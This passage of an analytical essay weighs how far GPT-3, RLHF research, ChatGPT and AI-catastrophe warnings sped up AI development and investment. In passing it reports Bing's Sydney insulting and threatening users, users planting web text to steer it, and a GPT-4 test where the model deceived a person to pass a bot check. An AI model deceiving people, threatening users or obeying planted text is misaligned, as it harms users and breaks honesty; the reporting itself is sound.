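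The optimist has better evidence about money, because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 1,400 times as much in 2026 as FTX and Open Philanthropy had put into Anthropic and OpenAI. The disagreement about people is harder to settle. Anthropic's success only weakly supports the critic's theory, because the company also started with several researchers who had built GPT-3 and later received billions of dollars from Amazon. To test the theory, we would need to know whether people who took superhuman AI seriously made better technical choices than equally skilled colleagues who had as many chips.

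The critic is right that starting a laboratory can speed up AI even if the founder never trains a model. But that doesn't make the people who helped start it responsible for everything it later did. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money, Nvidia's chips and Google's transformer, and by the same reasoning each of those companies would be responsible for all of OpenAI's progress.

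## How far did GPT-3 bring rival language models forward?

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Within two years, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea had built similar models. If GPT-3 prompted them, the people who pushed for it sped up other companies' work as well as OpenAI's.

### What the study compared

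Ben Cottier traced the spread of these models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text piece by piece, used its whole network on every piece, and was trained with at least 10²³ calculations on roughly as much text as the scaling laws called for. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations to train. By September 2022 he had found 12 other such models.

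He studied nine models closely, favouring those that resembled GPT-3 or were most influenced by it. Two of them, PanGu-α (from Huawei and its partners) and GPT-NeoX-20B (from the independent research collective EleutherAI), did not meet his definition. He used published papers, code and interviews, but few of the people who had built the models told him anything useful. Many of his dates and costs are therefore estimates, including most of the training dates below.

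| Model | Developer | Training finished | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 | May 2020 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | August 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 |

According to Cottier's main figures, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after 7 months and Meta had a deliberate copy after about 23. Both periods start when OpenAI published GPT-3, but the first ends when DeepMind finished training its model and the second when Meta published its copy. DeepMind was 14 months behind OpenAI in finishing training and 19 months behind in publishing.

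Meta's copy was also much cheaper to train. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million and Meta about $1.7 million, mainly because Meta had newer chips. Those chips would have made large models easier to build even if GPT-3 had never existed.

### Catching up and being moved forward

How long a rival took to catch up with GPT-3 doesn't show how far GPT-3 moved it forward. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, finishing PaLM around November 2021. GPT-3 moved Google forward by six months if Google would otherwise have built such a model in May 2022, but made no difference if Google would have finished in November 2021 anyway.

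A rival may have caught up with GPT-3 quickly because it was already scaling up its own models. Irving, who had brought the case for larger language models from OpenAI to DeepMind, told Cottier that DeepMind had started scaling up soon after he arrived in October 2019, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google was slower, but it had more than enough money and chips. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that someone would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but she couldn't say when, or whether Google would have made it a priority. GPT-3 may therefore have brought Google's work forward more than DeepMind's.

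### How Cottier reached six months

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 moved both Google and DeepMind forward by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. On that estimate, DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 without GPT-3, and possibly as early as January 2021 or as late as June 2022.

He started by estimating how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than experts would have expected, using three methods:

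- Past trends in training compute suggested that a model of GPT-3's size was due about 25 months later. He gave this a weight of 30%, because it predicted an average model rather than the largest one.
- Large models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend. Allowing for that, GPT-3 was only about two months early. He gave this a weight of 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large language models guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. He gave this a weight of 20%.

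The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier then lowered his estimate to six months, partly because Turc had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

The reduction from 11 months to six was a matter of judgement, and the 11 months are also uncertain because they depend on the 25-month figure. That figure is an average of five trends, which put GPT-3 between 9 and 75 months early. Cottier considered the 75-month trend very noisy and left it out when he calculated the margin of error, but he kept it in the average. Without it, the 11 months would fall to about nine. The wide interval is therefore more informative than the central estimate of six months.

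We can combine the two kinds of figure to estimate how much later the first model of this quality would have appeared without GPT-3. If DeepMind had still been next, its model would have arrived 7 + 6 = 13 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier thought another group would have needed only about six months to make the discovery independently, a figure he took from his estimate for Google and DeepMind. Six months seems too short, because DeepMind took seven even with GPT-3 as encouragement.

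### News, publication and excitement

Cottier could not tell whether Google and DeepMind responded to inside knowledge of GPT-3, to the published paper, or to the excitement that followed. Inside knowledge was possible because researchers at different companies talk to each other, and GPT-3 had probably existed for seven months before OpenAI announced it.

The paper itself drew little attention. OpenAI's staff deliberately made it dull and released it without the usual blog post. The essay *scaling hypothesis* describes "remarkably little interest from researchers". Public interest took off about seven weeks later, when early users showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. If this excitement spurred Google, OpenAI could have avoided much of the effect by publishing the paper without giving outsiders access to the model. But if inside knowledge was enough to spur Google, even keeping the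 paper secret might not have helped.

GPT-3's technical details seem to have mattered less to rivals than its example. Cottier estimates that knowing all of a model's training settings saves someone copying it about 8% of the compute. If OpenAI had also published its training code, Meta might have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI, a small group with few full-time workers, might have saved two months. Cottier also doubts that the open copies of 2022 helped the leading companies much, because they already had better models and their own code.

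Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner and that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they wanted to understand the possible harms before others had such models. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that concern about AGI was a reason for the delay, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". But four months is a lot compared with the six months by which Cottier estimates GPT-3 moved Google and DeepMind forward. If they were responding mainly to the paper, publishing it without the delay could have moved them forward by as much as ten months.

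### Christiano's case that scale was the main channel

Christiano thinks AI researchers persistently overrate clever ideas and underrate spending more money on larger networks. In his view, if safety-minded people sped up AI, they did so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner than others would have, above all by training GPT-3. He says they did this deliberately, expecting a big advance in capabilities, and not as an accidental side effect of safety research.

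He contrasts this with ordinary safety research. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects on capabilities, he would expect them to speed up progress by less than 1%. He thinks adding 10% more researchers to work directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on compute. He offers these as rough guesses and says the facts of each case should override them.

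Christiano has an interest in this conclusion, because it clears most safety research, including his own work on RLHF, and blames the people who scaled up OpenAI's models. But Cottier's evidence supports him on the main point. One determined group can make a large difference when its rivals have the money to do the same thing but aren't convinced it is worth doing. Google could afford a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI built one, and Cottier thinks OpenAI got there first mainly because it was more willing to spend the money.

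The safety community wasn't solely responsible for the speedup, because Amodei's colleagues had their own reasons for training GPT-3 and Microsoft supplied the computer. If either the safety-minded people or Microsoft had been absent, the full six-month speedup might not have happened.

### Would AGI also come six months earlier?

GPT-3 may have led Google and DeepMind to build large language models six months earlier, but that doesn't mean AGI will arrive six months earlier.

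Developers who start later can buy better chips, but at the growth rates Epoch AI measured, better chips would have made up only about five weeks of a six-month delay.

GPT-3 was also ahead of the trend, and that kind of lead can be temporary. If chip production is the limit on AI by 2027, having a large language model six months earlier in 2020 would matter then only if it led someone to build chip factories sooner. It might have done so by attracting investors, but we can't tell from when the model appeared.

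AGI arrives when the first company reaches it, so if OpenAI had stayed ahead throughout, progress at Google and DeepMind would have affected the date only indirectly. Competition could have made OpenAI work faster, and OpenAI could have learned from what its rivals published. For example, DeepMind tested the Chinchilla correction by training a new model with as much compute as Gopher. If GPT-3 brought Gopher forward, it probably brought the correction forward too, and DeepMind published the correction for anyone to use, including OpenAI.

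GPT-3 could have brought AGI forward by more than six months only if it permanently raised the pace of investment or research, and Cottier's study contains no evidence on whether it did.

If we accept Cottier's central estimate, six months is therefore a reasonable upper guess for how far GPT-3's influence on Google and DeepMind brought AGI forward. The true effect could well be only a month or two, because so many other companies and investors have had time since 2020 to make up the difference. These estimates leave out the help GPT-3 gave to OpenAI's own later work.

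### How soon do rivals match a leading model now?

In 2026 the leading companies' models are very close in capability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 had tied GPT-6 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points behind.

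Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow proprietary models within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open model with the first proprietary model to reach the same score. Several were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind in December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can handle. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

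For comparison, researchers waited about 23 months after GPT-3 before Meta offered them a similar model to download, and they had to apply for access. Raschka may understate the recent lags by counting from a model's public release, since the company may have had the model for months by then.

These are still catch-up times, and they can mislead in the same way as the dates for Gopher and PaLM. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper on how governments could verify limits on AI, distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level from how long the leader could stop work and stay ahead. In the paper, the follower does some of its own research but also absorbs the leader's knowledge, closing part of the gap each month. Without a leader to learn from, a company three months behind may therefore need much longer than three months to make the next advance.

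Even so, a leading company is easier to replace now than OpenAI was in 2020. Google could have built a model like GPT-3 at the time but had little interest in doing so. Today several companies are able to build the next model and are already trying. If Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew a new model that was slightly better than its rivals', another company would probably match it within a few months.

The excuse that someone else would have done it is stronger for routine improvements in 2026 than it was for GPT-3. It is weaker for a company that shows its rivals a new direction, because even rivals that follow quickly may have been slow to find it themselves. It also fails for the leading companies as a group, because the open-weight developers have been following them.

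## Did research on human feedback and the release of ChatGPT speed up AI?

GPT-3 impressed researchers and programmers, but most people never tried it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, reached the general public within weeks, and Google and Microsoft were soon racing to put chatbots into their search engines. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which its safety researchers had helped develop. If RLHF made ChatGPT popular, then research intended to make AI safer helped start the AI boom.

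### How RLHF works and why safety researchers wanted it

A language model starts by learning to predict text. At that stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because one question often follows another in the text it learned from. Developers can improve it with supervised training, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In RLHF, people also compare several of the model's answers, and developers train a separate score model to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that get high scores. Long Ouyang told Arize that human-written answers help at the start, but that RLHF doesn't strictly need them.

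All this takes far less computing and data than the initial training, which used 98% of the total for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Huyen (2023). Any company that could afford to train a large language model could therefore also afford RLHF, if it knew how to do it and thought it worthwhile.

Christiano gave his reasons for the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they approved of. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that researchers would start on harder problems, such as supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. He considered using simulated feedback for the first experiments, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded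 him to use feedback from real people.

The first paper covered Atari games and simulated robots. An attempt with language models in 2017 went badly, and Irving's team at OpenAI finished a better one in 2019. Christiano later admitted that he had been too optimistic in expecting more advanced methods to start working on fairly small language models. He was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size. He thinks the strongest argument that his work had little impact is that safety researchers could have worked on other things while waiting for somebody else to develop RLHF.

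### The argument over $10 billion

Christiano published his defence in January 2023 and said RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits. Habryka was baffled, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka set out some rough figures:

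| Step | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| All investment in AI in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation between years, about 50% of that | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Part of the variation that depends on products, about half | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| ChatGPT's $10 billion as a share of that part | 20% | 8% |
| ChatGPT's $10 billion as a share of all investment | 5% | 2% |

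Habryka started with the $10 billion rather than deriving it from these figures, then checked whether 8–20% was a believable share for the biggest AI product in years. He thought it was, and that even 40% wouldn't be crazy.

Another reader thought the totals were far too high. If four big companies each invested $50 billion in a year, each could hire about 55,000 people, when their workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000. But even if the totals were half as large, ChatGPT would still have raised investment by 2–5%, as long as its share of the product-related part stayed the same, and the estimates in weeks depend on that percentage.

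Christiano was willing to accept an estimated rise of 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

He didn't show how he turned percentages into weeks, but his rule of thumb, that 10% more researchers would speed up progress by about 3%, gives similar results. If the rule also holds for money, a 2–5% rise in investment speeds up progress by two to six days for each year it lasts, or about one to two weeks over three years.

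Habryka thought money attracted by ChatGPT would bring AGI forward three to five times as much as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1–2 weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka reached 8–16 weeks because he also expected early investment to attract more investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had intensified the race far more than anyone realised.

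The multiplier is the weakest part of his estimate. It comes from a guess, which he called random, that a dollar spent on AGI research brings AGI forward ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications. If a tenth of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research, then about half of the ChatGPT money would have to go there for the multiplier to be three, and about 94% for it to be five. Half is believable, but 94% is too high, since Google and Microsoft were also spending on search engines and office software.

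In February 2023, UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, according to a Reuters report quoted in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka then raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, which would bring his figure in weeks to 12–24.

### Can so many causes each be worth $10 billion?

Christiano had first objected that Habryka's reasoning would lead to assigning far more credit than there was. Investment in AI also depended on OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, Google's decision not to scale up language models aggressively, the success of transformers and much else. If every cause got as generous a share as ChatGPT, he said, together they would explain 100,000% of the variation instead of 100%.

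One reader replied that this could happen without any mistake, since marginal contributions can add up to more than the total. But Habryka was dividing a fixed $50–125 billion, so the original objection did apply to his calculation.

Christiano then noticed a mistake in his own objection. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, but their standard deviations add up to more than the total standard deviation. Suppose 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. In billions of dollars, each cause has a variance of 10² = 100, so together they have a variance of 100 × 100 = 10,000 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. Investment can therefore have a standard deviation of only $100 billion, even though the 100 effects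 would add up to $1,000 billion if they all pushed the same way.

The correction greatly strengthens Habryka's argument. If $100–250 billion is the standard deviation of investment and half the variance depends on products, the product-related standard deviation is $71–177 billion, not $50–125 billion. It would take between 50 and about 310 independent effects of $10 billion each to produce that much variation, whereas simply dividing the dollars gives only 5 to 12. ChatGPT would need to explain no more than 2% of the product-related variance.

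This makes $10 billion possible, but it isn't evidence that the figure is right. The causes also weren't independent, since ChatGPT couldn't have existed without OpenAI or transformers. The correction doesn't weaken Christiano's other objection, which was about replaceability. He thought much of the money would have come later anyway, so it made more sense to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward and by how long.

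### Would supervised training have worked as well?

RLHF deserves a large part of the credit for ChatGPT only if OpenAI couldn't have made a similar product without it. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka thought a similar product would have been much harder to make without RLHF, especially because OpenAI had to stop the chatbot from saying offensive things, which had ruined earlier chatbots.

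OpenAI made two versions of GPT-3.5 that allow a fairly direct comparison of training methods. It used supervised training for text-davinci-002 and RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out just before ChatGPT. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) tested both on nine kinds of language task. The RLHF version was about as good on most of them and worse on some. For example, when judging opinions in laptop reviews with no examples to follow, it was right 83.8% of the time, against 86.4% for the supervised version. With three examples, it scored 85.9%, against 85.4%. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like without making the model more capable.

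That only partly supports Christiano. The supervised version had also been trained on its own answers that human raters gave top marks, so the comparison shows the effect of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback. The tasks were also a poor guide to sales. A company releasing a chatbot worries about what millions of people, some of them hostile, can get it to say, and reading comprehension tests don't measure that.

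**Bing's Sydney.** In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, code-named Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. In a comment that Willison quoted in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* (2023), the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had rushed it out without OpenAI's RLHF. Habryka saw the release as the missing test of how a chatbot would turn out without RLHF. In his view, Microsoft had used the next best method and ended up with a product nobody could sell.

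Christiano thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002, which also had no RLHF, did not. Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney also used an early version of GPT-4 and could search the web, where users planted text to influence it. In March a Microsoft manager said that an update to Bing included models trained with RLHF, as Habryka had predicted, but Microsoft changed several other things too.

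Another reader suggested an explanation that fits both cases. RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones, and fear of terrible ones often determines whether a company releases a product. If so, Christiano is right about capability, and Habryka is right that RLHF mattered commercially.

Christiano also argued that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models because of GPT-3, and would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up AI. Habryka would have found the example of a team with no connection to Christiano more convincing.

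Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that he "decided to jump on the bandwagon" after OpenAI's safety team had applied RLHF to summarising text. He may well have come to RLHF without them, but he took the method from their work. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that outsiders with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT using supervised training. A single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. People would have had to correct the model's answers and retrain it several times, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

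The evidence suggests that a competent team could have made a good chatbot without full RLHF, but with more trouble and probably some delay. We can't tell from this evidence how long the delay would have been. Christiano told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2023), that RLHF was going to happen at some point and that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration".

### The research and the release

OpenAI could have developed RLHF without releasing ChatGPT when it did. GPT-4, a much stronger model, had finished training in August 2022, and Schulman told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. About 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff tried it and liked it but didn't rave about it. Schulman thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, though it also made up slightly fewer facts.

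Christiano gave a similar explanation. ChatGPT was free and simple to use, and most people didn't know how good language models had become. He thought it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but not to count it as $10 billion of extra investment. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

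| Estimate by | What it covers | AGI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT as a whole | 8–16 weeks |
| Habryka, if at least half the credit goes to RLHF | RLHF's contribution through ChatGPT | At least 4–8 weeks |

The two men therefore disagree less than the gap between a few days and 16 weeks suggests, because those figures are estimates of different things. Their estimates for ChatGPT itself differ by a factor of two to 16.

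Christiano thought that if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, the public would have noticed the progress when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by 15 weeks at most. Even if all later progress had depended on the boom, cheaper chips would have made up about a fifth of the delay, at the growth rates Epoch AI measured, leaving about 12 weeks. Research would also have continued in the meantime, shortening the delay further. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks is therefore close to the most that ChatGPT could have sped up AI in this scenario, and Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is more plausible.

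The limit would be higher if, without ChatGPT's success, GPT-4 had come out later or attracted less attention. Schulman later said, in Patel's *John Schulman*, that with full hindsight a few people could have built something as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If companies overlooked a possible product for years, they might not have noticed the next opportunity within 15 weeks.

An earlier boom also gave governments and the public more warning. Christiano told Patel that the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than speeding up AI in general, because without the publicity people would have started paying attention to AI later and had less time to prepare. Habryka worried more about the number of companies that joined the race, since he thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AGI laboratories.

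### The boom and post-training since 2023

The rise in investment lasted. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, more than Habryka's highest guess for all AI investment in 2023. Christiano's figure of less than a week was for a rise that lasted only a year, so it now looks too low. But the size of the boom doesn't show that ChatGPT caused most of it. Investors kept investing more as later models improved, which fits Christiano's view that the technology's underlying value matters more than any one product.

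Post-training (everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text) has become more valuable than Christiano's remarks about profits in early 2023 might suggest. By May 2024, GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original version on the Elo scale, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, meaning it would win about 64% of the time. Schulman told Patel that most of the gain came from post-training, including better data, more of it, and more rounds of collection. RLHF was only one part of this, and Christiano had expected it to matter more over time.

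More recent methods rely less on human ratings. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1 model had learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. The synthetic multiple-choice questions that Millidge described in Qwen3's training data may also teach a model to answer questions before anyone rates its answers. With these methods, RLHF looks easier to replace in 2025 than it was in 2022.

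RLHF gave companies years of practice in using reinforcement learning on large language models, which may have helped them build reasoning models sooner. Neither Christiano nor Habryka included this possibility in his estimate. If it is true, RLHF may have sped up AI more through reasoning models than through ChatGPT. But reinforcement learning was already a large field with many experts, including Schulman, and they could have tried it on mathematics problems without asking people to rate a chatbot's answers.

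## Did warnings of catastrophe draw founders and investors to AI?

ChatGPT attracted investors by showing them what AI could do. Some critics think warnings of catastrophe attracted them too, because anyone who says AI could wipe out humanity implies that it will be extremely powerful. Critics often combine three claims that need different evidence: that warnings inspired people to found AI companies, that warnings convinced investors of the technology's power, and that companies use warnings as advertising. Each could be true without the others. For example, a founder may act on a fear that no investor shares, and a company may use warnings as advertising without persuading any investors.

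### What the founders said

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, an essay on how warnings and AI progress may reinforce each other, cites the remark as its first piece of evidence. According to Salon, Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling but also right.

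Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he should know what influenced the decision. But he made the remark eight years later to tease someone who had been complaining about the AGI race, and it suited him to present a fierce critic of his company as one of its inspirations. His public comments from June 2015 are better evidence. He said then that AI would most likely destroy the world, but that some "great companies" would come first, so the danger clearly didn't put him off. We can't tell whether he would have stayed out of AI without the warnings, especially since rivalry with Google was another reason for founding OpenAI.

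Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that everything else the people involved had done with their lives mattered almost nothing by comparison. If he and Altman are both right, Yudkowsky helped bring about one of the events he most regrets. The scientist Michael Nielsen made a similar suggestion about effective altruists, that one of the biggest effects of their worries had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, said around 2021 that effective altruists had given Nielsen's suggestion too little thought, but he didn't say whether he agreed with it.

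A reader of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* pointed out that even if Yudkowsky's writing did lead to OpenAI, it sped up AI only as much as OpenAI did. The reader doubted that OpenAI's work had been pivotal, given what others would have done without it. Another reader thought blaming people who write about AGI was as unfair as blaming Einstein's 1905 work on relativity for Hiroshima. The comparison is imperfect because Einstein wasn't writing about bombs in 1905, while Yudkowsky was writing about the machines the companies wanted to build.

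DeepMind's founding is harder to attribute to warnings. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with influencing Thiel's early AI investments and inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, but it also explains that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the singularity. Thiel and the founder may have learned from him that AGI was possible and worth pursuing, without being moved by fear. Legg's interest was also partly his own. He popularised the term "AGI", and Yudkowsky's institute awarded him a prize for his work.

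Warnings about AGI usually claim both that people can build it and that it may kill them. A founder can act on the first claim and disregard the second. One reader of the *Toxoplasma* essay imagined an entrepreneur hearing that a machine could kill everyone and concluding that "it is certainly also strong enough to make us billionaires". An optimistic prediction could have given the entrepreneur the same idea. So even if founders say Yudkowsky inspired them, that doesn't show that his warnings did. The evidence that warnings drew founders is strongest for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because they took the danger more seriously than Altman did.

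### Why an investor might welcome a warning

In the early years, a warning needed to persuade only one or two rich people. Thiel offered Hassabis $1.85 million to start DeepMind, according to Salon, and Tallinn led a $124 million round for Anthropic. Tallinn's investment is the clearest case of one that a warning led to, since Yudkowsky had already convinced him of the danger. But he was worried about what AI would do, and there is little evidence that he took the danger as a sign that AI would be profitable.

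Later investors had different reasons. In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at more than 10%, according to *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026). For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts and investors whether this bothered them. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said it didn't, and that the end of civilisation didn't come up in meetings.

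Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that investors were mainly interested in revenue. He thought the warnings might even help AI companies, because governments and businesses that feared powerful AI would have to buy AI to defend themselves. He also thought the attention was useful to a company about to sell shares. His argument about defense works for dangers like hacking, where a bank can pay for a model that finds holes in its software before attackers do, but not for human extinction, which the bank can't buy protection against.

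Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared that the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would shrink other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek of Siebert worried more about ordinary failures, such as the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike. Peck spoke to only a few people, and they may not know what influences them. A story about a model too dangerous to release may still impress an investor who ignores predictions of extinction.

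Anthropic's filing to sell shares, made public on 26 October 2026, also contains warnings. Pages 26 to 120 of its 420 pages cover risks, according to *AI's exciting investment opportunity* (Carpenter, 2026). American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and leaving one out can lead to lawsuits, so the length of the risk section is poor evidence that Anthropic uses danger to attract buyers. A separate section near the front, on the importance of safety and ethical behaviour, is closer to a sales pitch.

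### Did the money follow the warnings?

If warnings drove investment, money should have arrived after them. The best-known warnings mostly came after a successful product or a large investment:

| Warning | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| Open letter calling for a six-month pause, March 2023 | ChatGPT had come out four months earlier, Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, and GPT-4 had come out the week before |
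| Statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, May 2023 | Google and Microsoft were already competing to build chatbots |
| The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Anthropic had announced a $13 billion investment round two weeks earlier |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares about three months earlier |

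These warnings can't have caused earlier investments, but they may have encouraged later ones. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that the 2023 letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The letter didn't scare investors off. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose about fifteenfold from early 2023 to late 2025. But AI products were also improving and gaining customers over the same period. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August.

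Progress in AI also makes warnings more prominent. The *Toxoplasma* essay notes that Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for years, but Time published him and TED invited him to speak only after major advances. If new models attract both investors and worried journalists, warnings and investment will rise together even if the warnings don't draw any investors.

The years before ChatGPT are therefore more informative. Yudkowsky was already warning about AI, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Apart from the 2015 pledges to OpenAI, the largest sums came only after the companies had results to show. Warnings may have influenced a few early backers, but products explain most of the later money.

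### How researchers could measure the effect

The critics point to timing and motive, and Peck's investors rely on their own impressions. Neither kind of evidence separates the effect of a warning from the effect of the product it describes, but an experiment could.

Researchers could give professional investors a description of an AI company and ask how much of a $100 budget they would invest in it. They would randomly assign some investors to also see a demonstration of the company's product, some a warning that the product was dangerous, some both, and some neither. Suppose the average investment was $20 with neither, $23 with the warning alone, $40 with the demonstration alone and $41 with both. The warning would then add $3 for a company with no product to show, but only $1 for a company with a good one. Researchers could also vary who gave the warning, to test whether investors respond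 differently to a chief executive, a departing employee and an outside critic.

Share prices offer another test. An event study compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return that the market's movements would have predicted:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the share's behaviour in earlier months. Coxon's resignation would be a suitable event because it wasn't part of a product launch. Anthropic's shares weren't yet publicly traded, but researchers could study the shares of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Nvidia, which sells chips to the industry. The result would still combine two effects, since a warning may make AI look more powerful and also make strict regulation more likely.

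### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns the promises into threats. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* calls it "a kind of techno doomerism" and says people often talk this way "when they're selling something". Critics with nothing to sell can also spread criti-hype if they believe a company's claims. The word fits only if the claims are exaggerated, so saying that a model can break into banks isn't hype if it's true, even if it helps sales.

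Some claims have been misleading. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's tests and failures, included a story about the model deceiving a person into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The card left out the prompts and human help behind the episode, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). The article suggests that such stories are better advertising than money can buy. The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to impress customers.

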